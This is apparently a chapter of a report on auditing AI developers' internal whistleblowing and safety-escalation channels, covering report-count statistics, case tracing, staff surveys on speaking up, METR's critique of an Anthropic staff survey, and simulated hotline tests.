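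Report volumes depend partly on which reports a company records. NAVEX customers that log reports from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, against 1.06 at those that log only hotline and web form reports. Staff awareness also affects volumes. Among Australian companies with 5,000 or more staff, ASIC found a median of 0.45 reports per 100 staff at those that regularly train staff on the reporting programme, 0.19 at those that train only new starters, and 0.05 at those that train no one.

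Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a company with many reports to a family whose teenager brings his problems to the dinner table. Many executives instead see frequent reports as a bad sign. In an article that NAVEX's *Research* reposted, the two professors wrote that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which a company can easily meet by not telling staff that the reporting system exists.

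A rise in reports can be a bad sign, as it may have been at Boeing after the door plug blew out. An auditor can partly work out the cause by looking at where the new reports come from. If they come from all over the company in the month after a training session, staff have probably learned about the channel, but if most come from one team that has just changed managers, that team probably has a problem.

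### Reports and later lawsuits

The best evidence that reporting helps is still the 2020 study by Stubben and Welch, which linked heavier use of NAVEX hotlines to fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. According to *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, published by NAVEX, the two professors had limited access to NAVEX's anonymised reports from 2004 to 2017, and the research group Good Jobs First supplied data on government fines. The professors measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of reports and how much information they contained, and compared that with the company's later legal record.

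Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of internal reporting systems was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1% less paid in settlements over the following year. These reductions were roughly half those found over three years. According to AIWI, heavier use was also associated with fewer and smaller government fines.

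This doesn't show that reports prevent lawsuits. The companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable. A profitable company can afford good lawyers and enough investigators, and its managers may feel less need to cut corners. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but not easily for good management. Having few legal troubles could also make companies more willing to invite complaints. A company that raises its report count, say by setting managers a quota, has no reason to expect the same benefit.

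A study with a comparison group comes closer to showing cause and effect. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (*The Accounting Review*, 2017) used US government records to compare companies accused by employee whistleblowers with similar companies. Misreporting fell at the accused companies and stayed lower for at least two years. But these employees had taken their allegations outside the company, so fear of regulators may explain the improvement, and the result is weak evidence about internal hotlines.

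Lawsuits and fines are also the wrong outcomes to measure at an AI developer, because a developer that ignores a biologist's warning and launches a model may break no law and face no lawsuit until somebody uses the model to hurt people.

### One or two reports a year

Take a developer with 2,000 staff and assume 1.5 reports per 100 employees, a little under the NAVEX median. It should expect 30 reports a year. If 5% of them concern AI safety, that makes 1.5 a year on average. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when reports arrive independently at a steady average rate λ:

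P(k reports) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

If safety reports follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5 a year (λ = 1.5), the chance of receiving none in a year is e^(−1.5), or 22%. The chance of one is 33%, of two 25%, and of three or more 19%. A healthy channel would therefore have a year with no reports about once every four or five years, and a rise from one report to three would not be evidence of a trend.

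The 5% figure and the assumption that reports arrive independently are both guesses. The table shows what happens if either is wrong, or if the developer's staff report at the Australian rate.

| Assumption for a developer with 2,000 staff | Expected per year | Years with no safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 reports per 100, of which 5% concern AI safety | 1.5 reports | 22% |
| The same, but two colleagues report each problem | 0.75 problems | 47% |
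| 1.5 per 100, of which 0.69% concern AI safety (NAVEX's share for product quality and safety) | 0.21 reports | 81% |
| 0.22 per 100 (ASIC's median), of which 5% concern AI safety | 0.22 reports | 80% |

A channel that nobody trusts would receive no reports in any year, so a year without reports should make an auditor somewhat more suspicious. If she initially thought there was a 20% chance that nobody trusted the channel, one empty year would raise that to 53% in the first row but only 24% in the last. She can't know which row applies, so one empty year proves little by itself. Three in a row would be strong evidence of distrust in the first row, where a working channel produces them about 1% of the time, but weak evidence in the last, where it produces them about half the time.

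Zero reports across all subjects is much stronger evidence. Even at the Australian median rate, a company with 2,000 staff would expect 4.4 reports a year and would get none in only about 1% of years. Yet seven of the 24 Australian companies with 1,000 to 2,499 staff reported none, far too many to be chance. ASIC accepts that some companies may settle problems before anyone needs a formal channel. But it tells companies with few or no reports to check whether staff know about the programme, trust it and can use it safely, and whether the company is recording reports correctly.

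Substantiation rates are also unreliable when a developer has only a few reports. If investigators substantiate two safety reports out of five, the rate is 40%. But if those five are a sample of how the company's reports generally turn out, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 85%. The middle 80% of organisations in the NAVEX sample have rates between 8% and 83%, so five cases can't distinguish this developer from most others. With 20 substantiated reports out of 50, the interval would narrow to between 26% and 55%, but collecting 50 reports would take a decade at five a year.

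### Right, wrong and overruled

NAVEX treats a high substantiation rate as a sign of well-informed staff and good investigators. That is fair for fraud but not for AI safety, where an employee can be right to raise a concern, or a company right to reject it, even if their judgment later proves mistaken. The engineer's concern about the mismatched checkpoint could end in several ways, and a biologist's objection to a lawful launch could end in another.

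| What the company found | Substantiated? | Did the escalation path work? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reused an old label, and the scores are valid | No | Yes, if someone checked before the launch |
| The scores came from the earlier checkpoint, but specialists judged the difference harmless | Yes on the facts, no on the danger | Yes, if the decision-maker recorded the reasons |
| The scores came from the earlier checkpoint, and the company learned this a week after launch | Yes | No |
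| Experts disagreed with the biologist about the risk, and the launch went ahead | Neither | Only if the decision-maker heard her first |

The only case with a clear "yes" in the middle column is the one the company handled worst. A target for substantiation would also lead staff to wait until they are sure before reporting, even though the company most needs to hear from people who are still unsure.

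A better measure is the share of concerns heard in time, meaning the number a decision-maker saw before deciding divided by the number staff raised before that decision. The auditor can also report how many hours the decision-maker had left when each concern arrived, and the share of reporters who got an answer with reasons. These measures can be gamed too. If a manager adds a concern to page 40 of a launch file, the decision-maker has technically received it, so the auditor should count it only if the decision-maker wrote a response. Because there may be only two or three cases, the auditor should report the result to the board as "two of three", with a paragraph on each case, instead of as 67%.

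### What retaliation counts miss

NAVEX found that investigators upheld 16% of retaliation claims in 2025, compared with 45% of harassment claims and 32% of discrimination claims. Perhaps more of the retaliation claims were mistaken. But an investigator who works for the company also has to decide why a manager gave someone a poor review, and the manager can nearly always offer a reason other than retaliation.

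Most of the retaliation missing from retaliation counts is never reported. The employee would have to complain to the company that she thinks has just punished her for complaining, and if her first report was anonymous, she would have to identify herself. A colleague whom the manager wrongly blamed for the report may not realise why he stopped getting projects. People who have resigned have little reason to file a claim. Much of the harm is also too small to report. One insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Of 75 Australian companies with at least one report that qualified for legal protection, 24 had received a report that raised concerns about the mistreatment of a whistleblower. The other 51 may have treated everybody well, or may have frightened staff into silence. NAVEX itself warns boards that a low number of retaliation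 reports doesn't necessarily mean there is little retaliation.

An auditor can look for retaliation without waiting for someone to claim it. She lists everyone known to have raised a safety concern in the past three years, including in meetings, and compares their ratings, pay rises, equity grants, assignments and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs who raised none. AIWI suggests publishing the share of reporters who have since left.

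Small numbers limit this check as well. If 10% of staff leave each year anyway, three or more out of six reporters would leave within two years about 9% of the time by chance. Some would also leave because they lost the argument, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI, and that isn't retaliation. So the comparison doesn't prove retaliation, but it can help her choose whose files to read and whom to interview. An outsider should make the comparison, since a vindictive manager could use a list of people who have raised concerns to target them.

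### Tracing a concern from the first message

Case tracing means following one concern from the first time anyone expressed it to the decision it was about. An auditor who starts from the case log and works forwards tests how the company handles the concerns it has logged. With 30 reports a year, she can and should read them all, because safety concerns may be filed under other names. NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types, and none mentions tests of AI models, so the engineer's report could end up under product quality, "other business integrity" or "other". At the Australian companies, only 39% of reports counted as in scope for legal protection. A concern about something that breaks no rule is the kind that a handler might mark as out of scope.

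To find concerns that nobody logged, she has to start outside the log. She picks the last ten launches, or other decisions on which safety mattered, and searches the month before each one for objections in team chats, document comments, review notes and meeting transcripts. For each objection she writes down:

- the exact words of the first message, and when its author sent it
- everyone who received it, and what each of them passed on
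- whether it ever got a case number
- what the decision-maker had read or heard about it when approving the launch
- what the author heard back

Suppose the engineer never filed a report. On Tuesday she asked in the evaluation team's chat, "Are these scores from the old checkpoint?" A colleague replied that it was probably just the label and that he would look. On Wednesday her manager told the launch review that there was "a labelling question, in hand". The head of evaluations approved the scores on Friday, and the company released the model on Monday. The case log for that week is empty, so the incident doesn't affect the report count, closure time or substantiation rate. A trace of the concern shows that the manager's summary left out the possibility that the scores came from the old checkpoint, and that the colleague never looked.

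If staff expect an auditor to read their chats, they may stop raising doubts in writing, and she would lose the evidence she is looking for. She should search only channels about the launches she has chosen, tell staff beforehand, and give managers her findings without names. A language model can pick out likely objections from thousands of messages, but she should read a random sample of those it rejected, because engineers often phrase objections as polite questions.

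She can also ask people who worked on each launch whether they had doubts and whom they told. Comparing the interviews with the chats gives a rough estimate of how many concerns both missed. If the chats contain eight concerns, the interviews turn up six, and four appear in both, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, of which she has found ten. If the case log has three of those ten, it captured about a quarter of the estimated total. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but outspoken people probably show up in both, so the true total is likely to be higher and the log's share lower.

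### Who publishes counts

No major AI developer publishes figures on how its reporting system performs, according to AIWI, which compared OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. That comparison is out of date on Anthropic's policy, so an auditor should check for newer figures. The governance section of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no promise to publish counts. The policy's annual outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the company documented a report without assessing whether the company's response made sense.

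Other industries are more open. Just over half of the Dutch companies in the study AIWI cites publish case statistics, mostly in their annual reports. NAVEX's software includes benchmark comparisons, so a developer that uses it would already have several of the figures AIWI wants published.

The one good reason for caution about publishing these figures is that they could identify the person who made a report. If a developer announces that it received a single safety report last year and rejected it, the engineer's colleagues may work out whose it was. The developer could publish three-year totals instead. A regulator or industry body could also pool the figures, as ASIC did for its 134 companies, but six developers averaging 1.5 safety reports a year would have only nine between them. Pooling would also hide a single company whose channel had failed. A better compromise is to publish the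 number of launches that went ahead with a safety concern still unanswered. A count of zero identifies nobody, and the public's claim to know about any such launch is stronger than the company's claim to keep it quiet.

### Signs of a paper-only channel

These patterns in the records should make an auditor suspicious.

- The log has no safety concerns for several years, while chats and review notes from the same period contain objections to launches.
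- A company with more than 1,000 staff has received no reports on any subject.
- Handlers close reports within a day as "referred", and the department that received them has no matching file.
- Closing dates bunch together in the week before each board meeting.
- Several cases end with the same sentence, such as "reviewed with the relevant team, no issue found", and nothing records who reviewed what.
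- Decisions on safety concerns carry later dates than the releases they were about.
- The board's papers give the number of reports but never describe one.
- Access records show that nobody opened the mailbox or case system for weeks at a time.

Auditors should look again at fast investigations even where the files seem complete. The four Australian companies whose investigations took less than three weeks on average substantiated 15% of reports, while slower companies averaged between 26% and 33%. Four companies are too few to prove anything, and some may have had easy cases. But if a developer answers every safety concern within hours, the auditor should pick one and ask the person who closed it to show her the two files he compared.

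## Staff surveys on willingness to speak up

Case logs and team chats show an auditor only the concerns that somebody expressed. Suppose an engineer notices a mismatched checkpoint, decides it is probably nothing, and closes the file. No record will mention her doubt, so the auditor can learn of it only by asking her. With a survey, the auditor can ask everyone the same questions, including people who saw something and kept quiet.

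Surveys also pick up retaliation that nobody reported. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, asks employees whether they have seen misconduct, whether they reported it, and what happened next. In its 2020 survey, 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. By contrast, formal retaliation claims make up about 1% of the reports in NAVEX's data. The two figures cover different people, and an employee may think a bad review was retaliation when it wasn't. The Initiative's figure was 44% three years earlier, and workplaces probably didn't change that fast, so part of the rise may come from how it ran the survey.

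### Psychological safety

The best-known survey measure in this area comes from Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. She defined psychological safety as a belief, shared by the members of a team, that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague's result. Members rate how accurate seven statements are. In paraphrase, they are:

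1. The team often holds a mistake against the person who made it.
2. Members can bring up problems and difficult issues.
3. Members sometimes reject others for being different.
4. It is safe to take a risk on this team.
5. It is hard to ask other members for help.
6. Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine my work.
7. The team values and uses my particular skills.

Agreeing with statements 1, 3 or 5 lowers the score. The researcher then averages the members' scores to get one for the team.

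Edmondson studied 51 work teams at a manufacturing company using interviews, observation and a survey. Teams with higher psychological safety scores did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of it performed better. Confidence in the team's ability did not predict learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety. She surveyed one company at one time, so her results can't show whether feeling safe leads people to discuss errors or the other way round.

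Later meta-analyses broadly support her. Frazier and colleagues (2017) pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with information sharing, learning and better performance. Sanner and Bunderson (2015) found that the links with learning and performance were stronger where work depends heavily on knowledge, as AI research does. Individual studies are less consistent. For instance, *How Psychological Safety Affects Team Performance* (Kim, Lee and Connerton, 2020) found no direct effect on the effectiveness of 104 South Korean sales and service teams, only an indirect one through learning behaviour and the team's confidence.

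The evidence on speaking up itself is more limited. In *Psychological Safety in Ghana*, Opoku, Choi and Kang (2019) studied 207 pairs of employees and supervisors and found that employees who got on well with their supervisor felt safer and spoke up more. A review of hospital research, *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*, covers 18 studies on the consequences of psychological safety. Seventeen relied on surveys, interviews or focus groups, and only one scored behaviour that researchers had observed.

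Edmondson's seven statements are all about one team and don't mention a manager's manager, a hotline or the board. Thiokol's engineers argued openly against the Challenger launch and might well have given their own team a high score, yet their warning never reached the people who approved the launch. An auditor can use the seven statements to learn whether the engineer would mention the mismatch to a teammate, but needs other questions to find out whether her concern would reach someone who can hold the release.

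A company-wide average can also hide low scores on the team that matters most. If 500 staff score 6 out of 7 and the 12 people who test models for dangerous abilities score 3, the company's average is 5.93.

### Nuclear plants

For decades, US nuclear operators have surveyed staff about raising safety concerns. The industry uses the term "safety-conscious work environment" for one in which staff feel free to take concerns to their managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said in a 1996 policy statement that it expects operators to maintain such an environment, and its 2005 guidance lists surveys as one way to check for it.

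Surveys at US nuclear plants typically ask whether an employee would raise a safety concern with her supervisor, senior management, the plant's employee concerns programme (a channel outside her chain of command), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They also ask whether she knows of recent retaliation and whether managers fix the problems that staff report. Asking about each recipient separately shows the company which channels need fixing. For example, 95% of a department might be willing to tell their supervisor but only 60% to use the concerns programme.

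The NRC has no pass mark for such surveys. Operators usually compare each department with its own earlier results and with other plants. That is sensible for a plant with hundreds of staff and years of data, but a developer running its first survey would have nothing to compare its results with.

Staff survey results helped lead to action at the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants in New Jersey. In January 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the operator, PSEG, that interviews with current and former staff raised doubts about how open managers were to safety concerns. PSEG commissioned a staff survey and outside assessments, which found weaknesses in the work environment. The survey helped to show how far the problem went. PSEG then gave the NRC an action plan and regular progress measures, and set up a board of executives to check proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation.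 The NRC kept the plants under closer oversight until 2006. Unlike PSEG, no AI developer has a regulator waiting for its response to a staff survey.

The nuclear industry also repeats the measurement. After corrosion ate almost through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC let the plant restart in 2004 on condition that outsiders assess its safety culture every year for five years.

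### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI ran the most relevant survey of AI developers' staff. Its founder, Karl Koch, discussed the early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded soon after AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025. He said 55% of respondents did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have, and the vast majority had received no training on one. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and no respondent was confident that a government would understand a report and act on it.

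AIWI recruited respondents by sending a separate link for each company through its own network, and then by an open call. It collected no names. People in that network are probably more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues are, so the share of staff unaware of the policies may be even higher than 55%. But people with a grievance may also be more likely to respond, which would make the results look worse than the reality. The percentages are also hard to interpret without the number of respondents. If 11 of 20 respondents had never heard of their policy, the 95% confidence interval would run from 32% to 77%.

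The comments may be more useful to an auditor than the percentages. One respondent quoted by AIWI felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. A former insider said managers would automatically hear if someone took training on internal whistleblowing. An auditor can check that claim in a few minutes by looking at the training system's notification settings, and if it is true, the fear of asking is reasonable.

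AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about concerns they could raise, the channels for raising them, barriers to speaking up, and how companies evaluate concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep impostors out, AIWI relies on its recruitment links, trivia questions that only an insider could answer, and checks for contradictory answers. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring may be harmless, but AIWI should explain it to people who worry about being identified. AIWI plans to publish a report and says it will not rank companies, which removes one reason for loyal staff to give overly favorable answers.

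Other research suggests the same problem but doesn't measure how common it is. Alessia Vlasceanu of the University of Manchester interviewed AI engineers, who described workplaces where raising concerns harms people's careers.

Surveys of the general workforce make poor benchmarks. British Safety Council's *Nearly half of UK workers afraid to flag risks, finds new research* reports that 45% of 2,000 UK adults did not feel safe raising mistakes or risks with their employer. TWinFM's *Three-Quarters Of People Feel 'Psychologically Safe' At Work* (2026) reports that 77% of frontline staff felt safe speaking up. A training provider ran the first survey, and a company that sells workplace software paid for the second.

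Managers' guesses are no more reliable. In the second survey, only 63% of senior managers thought their staff felt safe, which was too pessimistic. But HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in which 90% of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI, while three in ten employees were afraid to report harmful AI behaviour.

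AI developers survey their staff on many subjects, but outsiders see almost none of the results on speaking up. AIWI wants companies to publish evidence from anonymous surveys on whether staff know, understand and trust the reporting system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists 16 questions that the Institute put to developers. None is about what staff know or think, though such a question would be easy to add. Companies can also share results privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and staff survey results are less sensitive than most of what an evaluator sees.

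### METR's criticism of an Anthropic survey

Anthropic let METR examine a staff survey on a different subject, and METR's criticisms apply equally to surveys on speaking up. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development, based mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

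In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators objected to several features of the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero had to tick the same box.
- The title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and a label on the key table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
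- Five people at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five, and only those five, in direct messages.
- Sixteen is a small sample.

Anthropic said the five employees had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

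Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The count of participants who thought the model did not meet the threshold was therefore 11 at first, 15 after the messages, and 16 in the published report.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's record in public use. For future surveys, it asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, a description of how much each person had used the model, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage.

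A company could make the same mistakes in a survey on speaking up. A questionnaire titled "Our open culture" encourages staff to agree. If HR follows up only with staff who say they wouldn't report a concern, some will change their answer and the rest will learn that their answers were not anonymous.

### What people say and what they do

Even a perfectly worded survey has a basic weakness, because most people believe they would speak up and many of them don't. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) measured this gap in an experiment in Amsterdam. A researcher asked students to write a statement persuading other students to join a plainly unethical study of sensory deprivation. The participants could comply, refuse, or report the researcher to an ethics committee using a form left in the room. When the experimenters described the situation to 138 other students, 64.5% said they would report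 him, but only 9.4% of the 149 students who faced him did.

Laboratory findings about students may not apply to engineers at an AI developer, who have more time to think, more at stake and often a better understanding of the danger. But workplace research also finds that people's intentions are a poor guide to whether they report. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to whether people had reported. A factor that looks important in a survey about hypothetical cases may therefore matter much less in practice.

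The gap between intentions and behaviour also affects how to judge training. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, on subjects well beyond whistleblowing, and found that behaviour changed only about half as much. If the share of a developer's staff who say they would report a concern rises from 70% to 85% after a course, the auditor shouldn't assume that 15% more concerns will be reported.

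An auditor learns more by asking staff what they did the last time they had a concern than by asking what they would do. Staff may misremember, or be ashamed to admit that they kept quiet, but they are describing something that happened.

### People who don't answer

Suppose an auditor surveys 200 staff, 120 answer, and 90 of those say they would report a safety concern. The company can accurately say that 75% of staff would report (90 ÷ 120) only if the 80 people who didn't answer are like the 120 who did. Staff who don't trust the company have a good reason not to answer, so the survey may overstate willingness to report.

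Without that assumption, the auditor can only say that the share is between 45% (90 ÷ 200), if none of the 80 would report, and 85% (170 ÷ 200), if all of them would. The width of this range, 40 points, always equals the share of people who didn't answer, so an auditor gains more from getting more people to answer than from asking more questions. If 180 people had answered and 75% of them had said yes, the range would have been 67.5% to 77.5%.

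Another option is to pick 20 of the 80 non-respondents at random and have an outsider persuade all of them to talk. If eight of the 20 say they would report, the estimate is 32 for all 80 and (90 + 32) ÷ 200, or 61%, for the whole staff. Because the sample is small, the plausible range is still roughly 54% to 70%, but that is much narrower than before. The firm running the survey can find out whom to approach without linking anyone to their answers by having each person tick their name off a list that it stores separately.

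The survey also misses anyone who no longer works there. Employees who resigned after nobody answered their concerns have the most to tell, so the auditor should include staff who left in the past two years. The survey should also cover contractors and outside testers, since a survey of employees would not reach people like Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Labenz, who interviewed Koch and has donated to AIWI, says that OpenAI dropped him from the programme after he took his concerns to its board.

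### Asking about retaliation

Some people won't say they suffered retaliation, even in an anonymous survey, because a "yes" from someone on a team of eight could identify them. Two methods let people answer without revealing anything about themselves.

In a randomised response survey, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance decides some of the answers. In one version, each person privately rolls a die. On a 1 she answers "yes" whatever the truth, on a 6 she answers "no", and on any other number she answers honestly. Suppose 200 people answer the question "Has anyone at work treated you worse for raising a concern?" and 50 say yes. About 33 of those will have rolled a 1. The other 17 come from the 133 or so who answered honestly, so about 12.5% of staff have suffered retaliation:

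(50/200 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.125

A manager who saw one person's "yes" would know only that it had about a 42% chance of being true. But the estimate is also less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%, twice as wide as it would be if all 200 people had answered a direct question honestly. Some people also refuse to say "yes" when the die roll requires it, which pushes the estimate down. A meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) found that randomised response gave more accurate results than ordinary questioning, though many people still hid the truth.

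In a list experiment, the auditor splits staff at random into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams this year", and the other half sees the same four plus "My manager treated me worse after I raised a safety concern". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true. If the first half averages 2.10 and the second 2.25, the difference suggests the fifth statement is true of 15% of the second half.

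List experiments need far more people than one safety department can supply. With 100 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, so a result of 15% would be compatible with no retaliation. The method might work across the whole of Google or Meta, or in a survey that pooled several developers. For a team of 12, confidential interviews by an outsider are better than either technique.

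### Eight questions about events

Most of the questions below are about events in the past year. The last one tests knowledge, and the auditor can mark the answer right or wrong.

| Question | Answers to offer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Did you see or learn of anything at work that you thought could cause serious harm? | Yes, no, unsure | Shows how many people had something to raise |
| Did you hold back a safety concern in the past year, and why? | No; wasn't sure I was right; thought nothing would change; feared consequences; didn't know where to send it; assumed someone else had raised it; worried about my contract | Counts silent concerns and shows what stopped them |
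| Whom did you tell about your most recent concern? | Colleague, manager, launch review, reporting channel, director, outsider | Compare with the case log |
| How long was left before the decision it concerned? | Over a week, under a week, already decided, don't know | Shows whether it arrived in time |
| Did anyone tell you what was decided, and why? | Both, only the decision, neither | Checks the reply |
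| Did anyone ask you to soften, delay or drop a concern? | Yes, no | Finds pressure that leaves no record |
| Did your rating, pay, projects or treatment get worse after you raised it? | Yes, no, unsure | Points to possible retaliation |
| Without looking it up, where would you send a concern about a model due out on Monday? | The real channels, mixed with invented ones | Tests awareness |

Survey answers are most useful alongside other evidence, as at Boeing, where the expert panel had both staff surveys and interviews. If nine people say they used the reporting channel but the log contains four safety reports, the auditor should look for missing reports, though some colleagues may have filed together. If the log is empty and six people say they held back a concern, the company has a channel that staff don't use.

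Someone outside the company should run the survey, and managers should see no results for groups of fewer than ten. As Homewood and colleagues note, employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they never shared with senior management, though some will also censor themselves in front of outsiders.

The auditor and the board should agree before the survey which answers call for action. For most questions, the trigger might be a change since last year or a team whose answers differ sharply from the rest. One person reporting that they held back a concern about an unreleased model is enough. The last page of the survey should therefore include a link for sending such a concern straight to a director, so that the person has another chance to report it before release.

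## Simulated concerns and escalation drills

A staff survey can show that most engineers would use a reporting channel, but not whether their concerns would reach anyone. Auditors can test this directly by sending a simulated concern through the channel and tracking what happens to it. Financial auditors call this reperformance, the strongest of their audit methods.

### Soltes's test of company hotlines

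In 2017 Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of 250 companies drawn at random from 685 large and mid-sized US listed firms. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports the results, and an earlier working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), gives more detail on the method.

He first checked whether the hotlines worked. He called every phone line to ask whether he could report anonymously, and followed every web link. He could not test the hotlines at 19 companies, in some cases because the details were behind a staff login. Of the other 231 companies, 49 had at least one obstacle, or 20% of the full sample of 250.

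Soltes counted 53 obstacles of 12 types, 43 of them on the web. In 20 cases the company's link led only to the hotline provider's general home page, and the provider told anyone who called to ask their company for the right address. In 13 cases the form required details such as a location but did not list the correct options for that company. E-mails to four addresses bounced, and two phone lines were dead. One mailbox described as anonymous accepted messages only from staff e-mail accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the hotline thought Soltes had dialed a wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and say she could take his anonymous report.

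He then sent made-up inquiries through web forms and e-mail, in random order over two months. There were four:

- A city council member who votes on zoning wants to use the company's car park for an event at his child's school. Is that allowed?
- A supervisor wants to delay paying invoices so that this quarter's budget balances. Should the employee go along with it?
- A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally. Does that break company policy?
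- An employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons is losing work to colleagues who drink with clients. What should she do?

Companies closed about 10% of the inquiries without an answer or did not respond within two weeks. The rest took 4.7 days on average to send a first reply, which usually asked for more information. Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate when they claim that companies routinely ignore their hotlines. His conclusion seems right for the questions he asked, but if an engineer raises a concern six days before a launch, a first reply on the fifth day leaves only one day to investigate.

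The answers varied more in content than in speed. The 46 companies that answered the car park question without asking for more facts split about evenly between yes and no. Two companies sent the invoice question to human resources, although it was about accounting. Replies to that question were more likely to call the matter serious when a named person had signed them (18% versus 4%).

The design doesn't capture most of what an auditor of escalation paths wants to know. Soltes saw only what came back to him, so he couldn't tell who had read an inquiry, whether its wording changed as it was passed on, or whether it reached anyone with authority. He sent no follow-up, even when a company asked for details. He had no correct answers to check the replies against, so a prompt but wrong answer counted as a response. The companies were larger than average, and none of the inquiries was about product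 safety.

He also warned that a working hotline doesn't guarantee adequate investigations. An audit manager at the security company ADT wrote that its ethics line received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but that nobody had investigated them adequately before 2014. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme, which cost the company over $100,000.

Surprisingly, companies with a lower predicted risk of weak financial controls were more likely to have a broken hotline. Soltes suggests that fewer people there may need it, and that hotlines may work at first and then break down because nobody maintains them. Similarly, an AI developer that gets one or two safety reports a year could have a broken reporting form for months before anyone tried to use it.

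### What prosecutors ask and what AI developers do

The U.S. Department of Justice added questions about testing to its guidance for prosecutors in June 2020. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the questions are whether a company tests staff awareness of its hotline and whether it periodically tests the hotline itself, for example by following a report from start to finish. A company can do that with a real report, so the Department's questions don't require simulated ones. The guidance matters mainly to companies that prosecutors are already investigating.

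Prosecutors usually rely on evidence that a company produces after they have charged it. Soltes proposed that the FBI call the company's hotline before any charges.

Among AI developers, Anthropic makes the clearest commitment to testing its reporting channels. Its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy makes its compliance team responsible for testing the hotline periodically. The revised policy, which Anthropic (2026) released to staff in February and posted on 24 March, adds reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An auditor should ask for the date, method and result of each test, and whether anyone has tested the informal route. The auditor should also ask who ran the tests, because a compliance team that helps to operate a hotline has a reason to choose easy ones.

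OpenAI has moved away from safety drills. Under its first safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the Safety Advisory Group was to call for drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and to stress-test the company's response against the pressures of its business and culture. In the April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming (attacking its own models and safeguards to find weaknesses) and assessing how well the safeguards work.

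Red-teaming doesn't replace an escalation drill, because a red-teamer who breaks a safeguard the day before a launch still has to get the finding to someone who can stop the launch. Red-teaming is a good way to test a safeguard, though, and may well prevent more harm per hour spent than a yearly drill.

The 2025 wording may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists the changes as closer monitoring, earlier and tougher safeguards, and more computing power for studying how models reason and act. All of them concern models rather than the route a staff warning takes. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, while a drill would take a few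 people a few hours.

No AI developer appears to have published the results of a hotline test or an escalation drill, so an auditor who runs one will have no figures from other developers to compare with her own.

### Three kinds of test

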